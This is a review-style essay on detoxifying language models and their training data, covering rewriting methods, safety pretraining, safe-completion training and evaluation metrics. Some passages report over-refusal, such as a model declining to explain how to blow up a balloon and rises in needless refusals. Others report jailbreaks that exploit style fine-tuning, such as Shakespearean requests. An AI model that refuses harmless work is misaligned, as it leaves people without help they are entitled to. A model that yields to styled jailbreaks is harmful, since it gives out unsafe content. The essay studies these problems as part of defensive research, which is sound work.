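A developer can rewrite toxic text instead of labelling it. In *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites each toxic text while a small model trained on hate speech runs alongside it. At each word, the system compares the two models' predictions and penalises the words that the toxic model favours most. The more the predictions differ, the more words it penalises and the larger the penalty. Where the models agree, the system barely affects the rewriter's choices, so the changes fall mainly on the toxic parts of a sentence. The system produces several versions and keeps the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and similarity to the original.

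The researchers rewrote a collection of hate speech this way and fine-tuned four models on the result.

| Model | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 → 0.18 | 17.5 → 21.5 | 0.43 → 0.22 | 31.8% → 30.8% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.59 → 0.16 | 7.5 → 18.4 | 0.41 → 0.21 | 40.9% → 38.6% |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.79 → 0.16 | 16.7 → 22.9 | 0.42 → 0.25 | 34.1% → 32.8% |
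| Falcon 7B | 0.59 → 0.13 | 10.7 → 25.0 | 0.43 → 0.21 | 39.3% → 35.1% |

GPT-2 XL's toxicity started at 0.54, so the drop was larger than it appears in the abstract, where the starting value is given as 0.42, the score of the best competing methods. However, the models' output became roughly half as varied, and perplexity more than doubled for two of them. Shao and colleagues describe the effect on MMLU as negligible, but Falcon lost nearly a third of its margin above the 25% expected from guessing.

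The experiment also doesn't test the paper's central idea, that cleaning the data stops a model from learning toxicity in the first place. All four models had finished pretraining on ordinary web text before they saw the rewritten data. Because the method tries to preserve meaning, a false claim about an ethnic group could survive in politer words and become training data.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, are willing to change the meaning. They built their pipeline around harm as well as toxicity and used it to train SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, from scratch. A language model and a smaller classifier each rate web pages for risk from 0 to 5, and the system uses the higher rating. The training data then gets four kinds of treatment:

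- **Rephrasing.** A model rewrites risky pages so that they explain the danger or give the historical background. This produced about 100 billion tokens in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures.
- **Refusals.** Pages rated 4 or 5 become conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines, gives the reason, and offers an alternative where there is one.
- **Moral education.** Another model turns those conversations into articles on the same ethical point, so that the lesson isn't tied to chat.
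- **Tags.** A special harmfulness tag marks unsafe passages, much like Korbak and colleagues' "bad" marker.

The tag is also useful during decoding. A model that has learned where the tag belongs can estimate how likely it is to come next, and a high probability signals danger. SafeBeam writes several continuations in parallel and drops those where the tag is most probable. In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), SafeBeam tracks ten continuations and discards the riskier half. If the model produces the tag, the answer stops and an operator can show a prepared safe reply.

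Together, these measures reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4% without lowering scores on standard benchmarks, though the model refused harmless requests somewhat more often. In the follow-up, starting the safety measures earlier in pretraining made models more helpful on ordinary instructions but slightly increased needless refusals.

Rephrasing doesn't always preserve information as well as Maini and colleagues intend. In one of their examples, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation between a child and a parent about a picture "from a long time ago". The opening of the conversation explains the racism behind lynching, which the page doesn't, but leaves out the city and the year and adds trees that the page doesn't mention.

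### Whether to clean the data

Li and colleagues' finding is mainly an argument against deleting toxic text. They cite earlier evidence that filtering it out makes models worse at recognising toxicity and at most kinds of question answering. Korbak and colleagues accept much the same argument, so they label toxic sentences instead of deleting them.

Li and colleagues also compared their approach with two labelling methods, which add a toxicity score or a short description to each training text. Models trained with these labels scored 19 to 22 on ToxiGen and 28 to 30 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the weakly steered 4chan model scored 16 and 20. But nobody steered the labelled models, so combining labels with steering might work best.

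A model trained on 4chan is safe only while it is being steered. Without the steering vector, it is more toxic than a model trained on clean data, and anyone who can download the weights can leave the vector out. This is less of a risk for a company that runs the model on its own servers.

Training data should treat dangerous instructions differently from rude words. A model may need to be trained on a slur to recognise and avoid it, but it can decline a request for a nerve agent recipe without having been trained on the recipe. If the recipe was never in the training data, no jailbreak can make the model recall it. Li and colleagues' results are about toxicity and don't justify keeping such recipes.

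Keeping and labelling some toxic text looks better than deleting it all when the concern is rude wording, but the case for deleting or rewriting is stronger for dangerous content. All of these experiments used small models, and the best mixture for a large one is unknown. Developers still filter their data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal information and sexual or other unsuitable material from the pretraining data, then training a separate safety model whose behaviour the final model learns to imitate.

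### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

Chat models get most of their safety behaviour after pretraining, and for years that mainly meant learning to answer acceptable requests and refuse the rest. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) proposes safe-completion training, in which models learn to give safe answers whatever the user may have intended.

The model first learns from examples in which it reasons about the written safety policy. Reinforcement learning then rewards helpful answers and penalises unsafe ones in proportion to how much harm they could do. The model can earn the reward by doing what the user asked or by offering a safe alternative.

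Suppose someone asks how to open a locked shed without the key, and the reward is helpfulness minus harm (the rule and the numbers are invented). A refusal scores 0 for both, so its reward is 0. Step-by-step instructions for defeating the lock score 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harm, so their reward is 0.3. A general explanation of the options, with advice on finding a locksmith, scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0 for harm. Its reward of 0.6 is the highest, and the system doesn't have to decide whether the user owns the shed.

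OpenAI compared the method with refusal training in controlled experiments, and compared GPT-5, which uses the method, with the older o3. Safety improved on dual-use requests, which can serve innocent or harmful purposes. The remaining failures were less severe, and the answers were substantially more helpful. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence that the training method caused these improvements.

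Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *SHARD*, pursue a similar goal without a reward model. Like Constitutional AI, their method has a model revise its own answers and then trains it on the revisions. It has three steps:

1. The model rewrites a sensitive prompt to express a legitimate need that might lie behind it. Guidelines based partly on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that only harm to others justifies restricting someone, tell it what to remove.
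2. It revises its original answer to meet that need safely.
3. It trains on the *original* prompt paired with the revised answer, if a judge model found the revision more helpful.

After training, the model no longer has to rewrite anything. Llama 3.1 8B improved the most, with the judge preferring its new answers 89.7% of the time and its old ones 9.1%. Training on revisions written by a much larger model worked slightly less well, at 83.4% and 16.3%. The two Mistral models didn't benefit consistently from either set of revisions.

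The judge rated the old and new answers equally harmless in nearly all comparisons, and the guard model Llama Guard 3 classed 91.5% to 100% of the new answers as safe, depending on which model wrote them. The judge that measured helpfulness had also selected the training examples, which could have biased its ratings, but this is less of a concern because two other judge models reached the same overall verdict.

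When the models used the procedure without training, the gains came from explicitly harmful prompts, where the revised answers won 63.4% of the time and lost 21.4%. For harmless prompts, wins and losses were equal at 32%. The difference makes sense because the original answer to an explicitly harmful prompt is usually a bare refusal, which is easy to improve on. Rewriting the prompt contributes less than the method's name suggests. When Manoranjan and colleagues left out that step for two Qwen models, the results changed only moderately, but leaving out the answer revision made them much worse.

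### What refusals teach

The wording of refusals in training data has side effects. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split refusals into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reasons that follow. They fine-tuned models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, with or without the stock sentence.

With the stock sentence, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 39% of the harmless questions on XSTest. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it apologised and said it couldn't help with anything that might cause damage. Trained on the reasons alone, it answered 71% and explained how to inflate the balloon. Reasons that named the specific danger in each request raised this to 80%.

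Kim and Kim's explanation is that the stock sentence is the same for every harmful request, so the model learns to produce it in response to surface cues such as "blow up", whereas a reason depends on what the user wants. However, with reasons alone, the model's compliance rate rose from 2% to 6% on one of the two sets of harmful requests.

### When training on a style weakens safety

Training a model to write in a certain style can weaken its safety training, even if every example is harmless. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on a style, such as poetry, can become easier to jailbreak with requests in that style. A developer who fine-tunes a chatbot to sound warmer or more polite may therefore make it less safe without noticing, especially if the safety tests use only plain prose.

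The proposed remedy, SafeStyle, adds a few safety examples in the new style to the training data. GPT-4o identifies typical phrases in the training data and works them into 50 examples of safe answers to harmful requests. When three models learned to write poems, SafeStyle was the only defence that fully preserved the original safety of all three. Jailbreaks that asked for Shakespearean English had often worked even on the original models. SafeStyle lowered their success rate by 50.5 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 3B and 34 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The protection also extended to styles that weren't in the training data.

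## What the changes preserve and what they lose

Style transfer is meant to keep a text's meaning. This suits a fair point made rudely, but when the meaning itself is harmful, the rewrite has to change it to make the text safe.

### When the meaning is the harm

These three invented texts are all fairly mild:

| Original | Faithful rewrite | Safe rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| "Where's my damn parcel, you idiots? It's two weeks late." | "Where's my parcel? It's two weeks late and I'm fed up." | The same |
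| "With respect, people from that country are less honest, so think twice before renting to them." | "People from there tend to be less trustworthy, so be careful about letting to them." | "Check every tenant's references." |
| "So glad you're feeling better! You can stop taking your heart tablets now." | "As you're feeling better, you no longer need your heart tablets." | "Keep taking your heart tablets until you've talked to your doctor." |

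A single rewrite of the parcel complaint can be both faithful and safe. The advice about tenants is prejudiced but already polite, so a faithful rewrite changes almost nothing and keeps the prejudice. A safe version has to give different advice, and for the heart tablets it has to state the opposite of the original.

Researchers sometimes ask for both, as in *Text Detoxification* (2025), where a prompt tells the model to remove biases, discrimination and even "politically sensitive material" while preserving the original viewpoint. In the advice about tenants, the bias is the viewpoint, so the model has to ignore one of the instructions, and the prompt doesn't specify which.

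Some methods preserve the user's legitimate purpose instead of the text's literal meaning, including CR4T's rules for removing and inserting content, SHARD, and safe-completion training. This makes sense for a chatbot's answer, because the user cares about the purpose and not about the draft. But the system is then writing a new answer, so similarity to the draft no longer indicates success, and somebody has to check whether the new answer is true. The system also has to guess the purpose correctly. Someone who wants to get into a neighbour's wifi may just need an internet connection, or may want to spy on the neighbour, in which case there is no legitimate purpose to preserve.

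The argument is weaker for a person's own post. The author of the advice about tenants may well want landlords to find reliable tenants, and checking references would help, but the author didn't write that. Publishing the rewritten advice under the author's name attributes to them an opinion they may not hold and hides their actual opinion.

### Texts that nobody can detoxify

Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, call a text non-detoxifiable if removing the toxicity would change its meaning. The ParaDetox researchers had left such sentences out of their data. DetoxLLM, the system that Khondaker and colleagues built, accepts them and tries to warn the user:

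1. A fine-tuned LLaMA 2 model with seven billion parameters explains why the text is toxic.
2. It writes a non-toxic version, even if that means changing what the text says.
3. A second model, the paraphrase detector, compares the two versions. If their meanings differ, the system adds a warning.

The researchers tested the detector on two kinds of sentence pairs. The first kind, which people had written for ParaDetox, should count as paraphrases. The second kind, which matched DetoxLLM's attempts at detoxification with the original sentences that people had been unable to detoxify, should not. The detector had an accuracy of 82.73% and an F1 score of 83.13, compared with 79.33% and 80.88 for the best of six general-purpose detectors.

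That lead is modest, and the detector still misclassifies about one pair in six. The test may also be easier than real use. The human writers changed as little as possible, whereas DetoxLLM rewrites heavily, so a detector could do fairly well just by measuring how much of the text had changed.

On text from a mix of websites, a classifier judged 96% of DetoxLLM's rewrites non-toxic, compared with 68% for the BART model trained on ParaDetox. DetoxLLM's content similarity was lower, at 58% compared with 82% for BART. Khondaker and colleagues accept this because they consider removing toxicity more important than avoiding a few alterations. Human raters gave 67.5% of DetoxLLM's rewrites one of the top two grades for being non-toxic and keeping the meaning, compared with 40.6% for BART. For non-detoxifiable texts, though, the raters used a separate scale that rewarded non-toxic output whether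 or not it kept the meaning.

Later researchers disagree about whether to rewrite such texts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites*, considered hate speech unsuitable for rewriting and removed it before building their dataset, ToxiRewriteCN. Of the 5,132 sentences that passed their filters, annotators discarded 2,856 (56%) as too toxic.

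El-Haj (2026), in *AraDetox*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 10,500 Arabic posts from collections of hate speech and abuse to remove the offence. If a model refused or substantially changed the meaning, it had to try again. Three native speakers checked 2,400 of the rewrites. They found that 87% to 93% removed the offence and 86% to 93% preserved the meaning, depending on the model and the variety of Arabic.

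Those figures are surprisingly high if hate speech can't be detoxified. The raters may have stopped seeing a hostile claim as offensive once the insults were gone. El-Haj instructed the models to keep each post's target and stance. This works for a quarrel, where "No, you are the dog, you pig" became a complaint about the other person's unacceptable behaviour. But the same instructions could leave the accusation in place when a post attacks a religious group.

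*Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2024) suggests deleting the most toxic texts, which would probably lose their meaning in a rewrite, and softening the moderately toxic ones. But a high toxicity score doesn't mean a text is hard to detoxify. A parcel complaint full of swear words would score high but be easy to fix, while the polite advice about tenants would score low and pass through unchanged.

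### Small edits and free rewrites

A rewriter can preserve more of the original by changing less of it. Bhan and colleagues took this approach using counterfactuals, which researchers normally use to explain a classifier's decisions. A counterfactual is a version of the input with the smallest change that reverses the decision. If the decision is "toxic", the counterfactual is a minimally edited text that the classifier accepts. Their method finds one as follows:

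1. The program measures how much each word contributes to the "toxic" verdict.
2. BERT replaces the most important words, and the program continues from the best candidates until the verdict changes.
3. The program works out which replacements mattered most and repeats the search with that information, to avoid needless changes.

It prefers candidates with a high value of

p(non-toxic) − 0.3 × ½(1 − s)

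where s is the candidate's similarity to the original. The similarity term has little influence, since even a candidate with a similarity of zero loses only 0.15. The method probably preserves content mainly because it replaces so few words. In one example, the first search replaced a swear word but also changed "you" to "they". The third step is meant to prevent such mistakes, but it raised average similarity by at most 2%.

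Bhan and colleagues compared their method with three older rewriters on the datasets that Hallinan and colleagues used for MaRCo. The table shows how similar the rewrites were to the original text and the share that a separate classifier labeled non-toxic.

| Method | Similarity, microaggressions | Similarity, biased posts | Similarity, adversarial hate speech | Non-toxic, microaggressions | Non-toxic, biased posts | Non-toxic, adversarial hate speech |
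|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CondBERT | 66.2% | 75.6% | 68.8% | 98.1% | 95.9% | 92.3% |
| MaRCo | 65.2% | 74.7% | 68.4% | 82.1% | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| ParaGeDi | 78.4% | 75.6% | 71.2% | 91.6% | 91.7% | 89.9% |
| Counterfactual editing | 84.6% | 90.2% | 86.4% | 95.1% | 87.6% | 82.9% |

Counterfactual editing kept the most content on all three datasets but removed less toxicity than CondBERT. Its rewrites were also less fluent than the originals, while ParaGeDi's were more fluent. Five people ranked some of the rewrites by toxicity, but nobody rated how well they preserved meaning, so only automatic scores support the advantage in content.

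Searching for the smallest change that satisfies a classifier can also find ways to fool it. A rewrite that stays very close to the original and passes the classifier may have lost its insult, or it may still contain an insult that the classifier no longer detects. Bhan and colleagues warn that people could use a detoxifier to get abuse past a filter.

*When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (Park, 2026) compared small edits with free rewrites. Qwen 2.5 7B rewrote 60 English texts with two prompts. One marked the harmful words and told the model to change only those, and the other let it rewrite the whole sentence. Then 31 annotators compared each pair without knowing which prompt had produced which rewrite. The last column covers the remaining annotators, who saw no clear difference.

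| Original | Small edit | Free rewrite | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're a fucking waste of space." | "You're a waste of space." | "You don't seem to be contributing much right now." | 25 to 4 for the free rewrite |
| "You're a liar and a fraud. Everyone knows you're fake." | The person is "not being entirely honest" and may not be authentic | The speaker has concerns, suspects a misunderstanding and proposes to clear it up | 23 to 8 for the small edit |
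| "That was a dumb comment—think before you speak." | "That was a thoughtful comment—think before you speak." | "Next time, consider your words more carefully." | 26 to 4 for the free rewrite |

The first small edit removes the swear word but leaves the insult. The second free rewrite turns an accusation into an offer of reconciliation. In the third example, changing one word turns criticism into praise and makes the sentence nonsensical.

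Annotators preferred the free rewrite on 39 texts and the small edit on 15, with no clear preference on the other six. Those who chose the free rewrite mostly said that it reduced the toxicity better or that the small edit hadn't done enough. Those who chose the small edit mostly said that the free rewrite changed too much.

Free rewriting beat small edits 26 to 1 on texts labelled mild but lost 14 to 13 on those labelled strong. Nobody validated the labels, and Park warns against using them to choose a method, so these results don't show that severe abuse calls for smaller edits.

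### Lost anger and added content

Anger is often part of the message. Wang and colleagues give the example of a customer who complains about a slow delivery and calls somebody an idiot. A word filter blocks the complaint, while an agent who reads a very polite rewrite may not realise that the customer is upset. Their dataset therefore contains rewrites that remove the abuse but keep the anger.

Of the 17 models tested, those least likely to make a complaint too polite often left it abusive. A classifier judged only 5% of the rewrites by OpenAI's o1 over-polite but 39% still toxic. For GPT-4o, the figures were 15% and 18%. Abuse that builds up over several turns of a conversation was harder still to remove. Another classifier accepted less than 56% of the rewrites of these conversations, even those by GPT-4o and Qwen-Max.

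In 79 of 100 comparisons, annotators preferred a rewrite that kept the emotion to an over-polite one. They were judging which version better preserved the user's intent while removing the toxicity, a criterion that rather favours the first kind. The result doesn't establish which version the recipient would prefer.

Formal language also seems to weaken a post's emotion. In AraDetox, sentiment classifiers labelled 72% to 75% of the original posts negative. For rewrites in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, the share fell to between 49% and 60%. For rewrites in Gulf, Levantine and Egyptian Arabic, it stayed between 65% and 74%. The classifiers may score formal Arabic differently, so readers may not notice the same loss.

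Rewriters also add content. The Arabic raters found new content in 12% to 18% of Gemini's rewrites and about 24% of GPT-5's in the three dialects. El-Haj thinks the additions generally supplement the message without altering it, but even a harmless addition is something the post's author never said. Models may add content more often than people do. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) examined pairs in nine languages and found that most changes deleted or rephrased the toxic parts, while only 2% to 14% inserted something new.

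A rewrite can sound kinder but get a fact wrong. In one example that Mukherjee and colleagues use to illustrate style transfer, the original text contains an insult and the remark that "it's not that difficult". The polite version says "it's not as simple as you thought", which reverses the claim about the task's difficulty.

### Dialects and identity groups

A system can also suppress text that was never toxic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research on how this happens, most of it from 2018 to 2022. Models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Annotators were less likely to label these tweets offensive when they knew the probable dialect, so part of the bias comes from the annotation. Names of identity groups can also become false signals of toxicity if they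 appear too often in abusive training examples.

Decoding methods can magnify such errors. Suppose, using made-up probabilities, that DExperts' expert gives "gay" a probability of 0.001 after "My brother is". Its anti-expert gives the word 0.004 because it was common in abusive comments. At the usual strength of α = 2, DExperts multiplies the word's base probability by (0.001 / 0.004)², or one sixteenth, before rescaling. This makes the model much less likely to write a harmless sentence.

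In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested detoxification techniques of the period, including PPLM and GeDi, on prompts in different dialects and prompts that mentioned different groups. They evaluated the quality of the continuations with automatic measures and human raters. Detoxification made the models less useful for African American English and for text that mentioned minorities. Xu and colleagues traced the problem to toxicity data that falsely associated such text with toxicity, so people who write in that dialect get a worse model even when they write nothing rude.

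*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports two kinds of loss from detoxification. Models got worse at handling text *about* a group, tested with passages on gender and ethnicity, and text *by* its members, tested with tweets in African American English.

Those experiments used models that predate today's chatbots, but the bias has also turned up in newer components. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports bias against African American Language in reward models, which guide decoding methods such as ARGS. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) examines emotion classifiers, focusing on the dialect as spoken in Los Angeles. A rewriter that relied on such a classifier to preserve a writer's anger might add anger that the original text didn't express.

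More precise methods may do less damage. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) steers a small Gemma model using a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates the model's hidden activations into features, some of which relate to toxicity. The researchers asked the steered model about the history of swear words and why racial slurs are harmful. It answered much as before, except that it censored or garbled some words. The researchers call this the ideal outcome, but it might not suit readers who need to know which word is being discussed. They judged the answers by reading them, without a systematic test.

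Detoxifying text in other languages risks making it all sound like formal English. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, warn that detoxification can suppress dialects, reclaimed slurs and speech that mixes languages. A common workaround is to translate a text into English, detoxify it and translate it back, which can lose anything that has no English equivalent. Dan and colleagues expect languages with little training data to suffer most, because models have learned less about how people write in them. They ran no experiments, and they call for benchmarks that measure what detoxification preserves as well as what it removes.

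AraDetox offers a little direct evidence on whether rewrites preserve dialect. GPT-5's rewrites in Gulf and Levantine Arabic used words more typical of the Egyptian reference texts than of the intended dialects, while Gemini's matched the intended dialects better. The dialects share much of their informal vocabulary, which may explain some of this. The human raters didn't judge whether the dialects sounded authentic.

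### Who should decide on a rewrite

Rewrites lose emotion, add content and work less well for some dialects than others, so there is a good case for offering them only as suggestions, as Moskovskiy and colleagues propose. The writer knows whether "perra" meant a dog or an insult, and can spot a reversed meaning that a paraphrase detector would miss.

DetoxLLM's explanations could help people make that choice. Two annotators gave 70% of them the top grade for being convincing, and Khondaker and colleagues infer that users would be motivated to change their text. That inference is optimistic, because the annotators hadn't written the insults, and someone in the middle of an argument may be harder to persuade.

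The main argument for automatic rewriting is that a suggestion doesn't protect anyone if the writer ignores it, and people who mean to hurt somebody have reason to ignore it. Live chat also leaves little time for choosing between versions. A notice that the system has changed a message, as on Roblox, keeps readers from mistaking the new wording for the writer's own. But the writer still hasn't agreed to that wording, and readers can't tell from the notice whether the system removed a swear word or reversed an opinion.

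Automatic rewriting can also hurt the person it is supposed to protect. El-Haj points out that it may remove important evidence of abuse. Someone who receives a softened threat may not recognise the danger and has less to show a moderator or the police. A site that rewrites messages should therefore keep the originals and let recipients see them on request.

Bhan and colleagues would leave the decision to human moderators, who would read the softened drafts, which would spare them some distressing text. But a moderator who reads only the draft can't tell what was removed from the original. The writer also has no say in this arrangement, and if the classifier is biased against a dialect, speakers of that dialect would have their words changed most often.

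As a compromise, a site could reasonably mask swear words automatically, since everyone can see the masking, and offer larger changes to the writer as suggestions. If the writer rejects a suggestion, the site can still publish or remove the original under its ordinary rules. When text can't be detoxified, removing it openly is more honest than publishing a harmless opinion that the author didn't express under their name.

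Changing a user's question requires the user's consent, unlike changing a chatbot's answer, which has no human author. If the system replaces a request about ending the world with one about understanding the universe, it should tell the user which question it answered.

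## How safety, meaning and fluency are measured

Most scores for rewriters and controlled generators come from programs because human ratings are slow and expensive. A program's score is useful only if people would mostly agree with it, but people often disagree with several popular scores.

### Three scores multiplied into one

The usual summary of a rewriter's quality is J, the joint score. Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, describe the version that TextDetox used in 2024. It has three parts, each between 0 and 1:

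- **Style accuracy** is the probability that the rewrite is neutral, according to a classifier trained on toxic and neutral text in many languages.
- **Content similarity** compares the rewrite with the original. A model called LaBSE turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the program calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists, a · b / (|a| |b|). For the lists (2, 1) and (1, 2), this is 4/5, or 0.8. Identical sentences score 1.
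- **Fluency** is the overlap in short character sequences between the rewrite and one that a person wrote, a measure called chrF.

The program multiplies the three parts for each rewrite and averages the products. Suppose the original is "This plan is total crap and it'll cost a fortune." These are three possible rewrites, with invented scores:

| Rewrite | Style | Content | Fluency | J | Plain average |
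|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Plan is bad, will cost a fortune." | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| "This plan is total crap and it will cost a fortune." | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.65 |
| "I disagree." | 0.99 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.76 |

A plain average would score "I disagree" almost as high as the good rewrite. Multiplication separates them because a low score on one part greatly reduces the product. But the product is still 0.30 for a reply that has lost nearly everything the writer meant.

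The program has to multiply the style, content and fluency scores for each sentence before averaging across sentences. Suppose a system never produces a good rewrite because it copies half of its inputs almost unchanged and answers "I disagree" to the rest. Its average scores are 0.52 for style, 0.65 for content and 0.95 for fluency. Multiplying these averages gives a respectable 0.32, while multiplying sentence by sentence and then averaging gives 0.17. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2025*, the competition's home page, defines J in the second, stricter way.

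### A human rewrite as the yardstick

The 2024 formula penalises good rewrites that change many words. For 2025, the organisers therefore brought a human rewrite into every part. If s is the original, g the system's rewrite and r the human one, then

J = average of style(s, g, r) × content(s, g, r) × fluency(s, g, r)

The content part becomes

content = 0.4 cos(s, g) + 0.6 cos(g, r)

Under the new style-scoring rules that Dementieva and colleagues describe, a rewrite scores zero if the classifier finds it more toxic than the original, and one if it finds it less toxic than the human version. Fluency is now scored with xCOMET-lite, a compressed model built to grade machine translation, which considers the original, the rewrite and the human version.

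The new content formula scores human rewrites above unchanged copies of the toxic originals, as the organisers wanted, but only narrowly. In English, the rewrites scored 0.928 and the copies 0.892. Both scores imply an average cosine similarity of 0.82 between a human rewrite and its original, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.82 = 0.928 and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.82 = 0.892. Under the 2024 formula, the copies would have scored 1 and the human rewrites 0.82.

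Copying still scores far higher than the 0.045 in the invented example. A baseline that returned every toxic sentence unchanged had an average J of 0.475 in the nine languages with training pairs and 0.482 in the other six, so a system can score about 0.48 without changing anything. In the six languages without training pairs, the baseline beat one team's system (0.471) and nearly matched OpenAI's o3-mini (0.484). In Amharic, it scored 0.461, while GemDetox, which won the competition, scored 0.446.

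The style part is the cause, because unchanged toxic sentences received an average style score of 0.533 in English and 0.730 in Amharic. Dang and D'Elia print a formula that differs from the organisers' rules and may explain the English figure. It averages the classifier's probability that the text is neutral with a point for comparing well with the human rewrite, but as printed, the point goes to texts less likely to be neutral than that rewrite. A toxic copy with a probability of 0.05 would then score (0.05 + 1)/2, or 0.525. The match could be a coincidence, because the human rewrites scored a perfect 1.0 for style, which fits the organisers' rules better.

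### How well the scores match human ratings

Protasov and colleagues compared automatic scores with ratings by native speakers of Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Ukrainian. The raters judged the output of 20 systems from the 2024 competition on 100 toxic sentences per language, a total of 16,600 pairs. They rated each rewrite as fluent, partially fluent or not fluent, and decided whether it meant the same as the original. They also chose the more toxic text in each pair, and the order of the two texts was not fixed, so it didn't reveal which was the original.

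The researchers then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each automatic score and the ratings. The correlation is 1 if both give the rewrites the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

The character overlap used as the fluency score in 2024 had almost no relation to judged fluency in Arabic, Chinese, English, German and Ukrainian, because it measures how closely an output resembles one human rewrite. If the human rewrite of the printer reply is "It isn't plugged in", then "The plug is out" scores badly even though it is fluent, while "It isn't plugged in in" scores very well despite the extra "in".

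The xCOMET models did better, but their correlations with judged fluency ranged from weak in German and Hindi to moderate in Amharic and Russian. PAN nevertheless reports a "perfect correlation" for models of this type, and Dang and D'Elia repeat the claim as "near-perfect". The nine-language study, which shares several researchers with the competition, supports neither description.

For content, the old comparison of the rewrite with the original matched the ratings best in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German and Hindi. Adding the human rewrite made the match worse. Protasov and colleagues suspect that raters favoured rewrites that stayed close to the original wording, and they still recommend measures that use a human rewrite. But the raters had to say whether the original and the rewrite meant the same, so it isn't surprising that comparing those two texts predicted their answers.

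The old J had the lowest correlation with human ratings in every language. The revised J correlated best in Amharic, Arabic, German, Hindi and Russian. In the other four languages, an even simpler product of xCOMET-lite and the new style score correlated best, so a separate content score did not improve the correlation there.

Protasov and colleagues also tested model judges, which are language models that grade text. They prompted six existing models and fine-tuned a smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, on human ratings of rewrites from 14 of the systems. The comparison uses only rewrites from the other six systems.

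| Quality | Metric or classifier | Prompted judges | Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | xCOMET-lite clearly beat the prompted judges in Amharic and Chinese | Llama 3.3 70B did best in Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Ukrainian | Best in English, weak in most other languages |
| Content | Weighted similarity beat the prompted judges in six languages | Behind in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German, Hindi and Ukrainian | At or near the top except in Spanish and Ukrainian |
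| Toxicity | The revised classifier score beat the prompted judges only in Chinese | GPT-4.1 mini did well in all nine languages; a DeepSeek model did best in Russian | Best in Amharic, Chinese, English, German and Ukrainian |

No grader is best at everything, and these results depend on the test set. On an older Russian collection, with 15 systems and 875 toxic sentences, the classifier judged toxicity better than two model judges, although nearly all the model judges had beaten it on the Russian part of the nine-language data.

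Fluency is particularly hard to learn from these ratings because most of the rewrites were fluent. In the training data that Dementieva and colleagues prepared for the 2025 judges, 11,295 of 12,279 rewrites had a positive fluency rating. Their fine-tuned models learned to label every rewrite fluent, which was correct for 92% of the examples but identified none of the disfluent ones. None of the judges they prompted without fine-tuning had a correlation above 0.35 with the fluency ratings, so the organisers kept xCOMET for measuring fluency.

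### Small edits that change the meaning

Similarity scores can seem more reliable than they are when the bad rewrites in a test are also the ones that change the most words. To avoid this, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, made two rewrites of each original. One changes the style a lot but keeps the content, and the other stays close to the original wording but contains a deliberate mistake.

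In one example, the original headline reports that the president of China lunches with the president of Brazil. A gushing rewrite about "Great Presidents" keeps both people. The other rewrite barely changes the headline but replaces the Brazilian president with the "Brazilian first lady". A similarity score tends to be higher for the second rewrite because more of its words match the original.

The researchers wrote 100 of the test's 500 samples by hand and generated the other 400 with GPT-4o-mini. Three people rated each sample, and they agreed well on content. The table shows how each score correlates with the human ratings. The second column averages the correlations across five older datasets of real systems' output, and the last column covers the 50 detoxification samples in the new test.

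| Content score | Older datasets | New test, all samples | New test, detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the original (BLEU) | 0.57 | −0.17 | −0.45 |
| Cosine similarity (LaBSE) | 0.62 | 0.01 | −0.13 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Likelihood method, 8B model | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 70B as judge | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

On the older data, cosine similarity and the model judge look equally good. On the new test, the judge's correlation rises to 0.82, while cosine similarity's drops to 0.01. The content part of J also uses LaBSE.

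Cosine similarity may still be useful on ordinary output despite the 0.01 result. Pauli and colleagues designed the samples so that the wrong rewrite would usually be the more similar one, and few real systems fail so consistently in that way. But the test does show that a rewrite can score high on similarity even when its meaning has changed. For example, changing one word, "stop", to "keep" reverses the advice about heart tablets.

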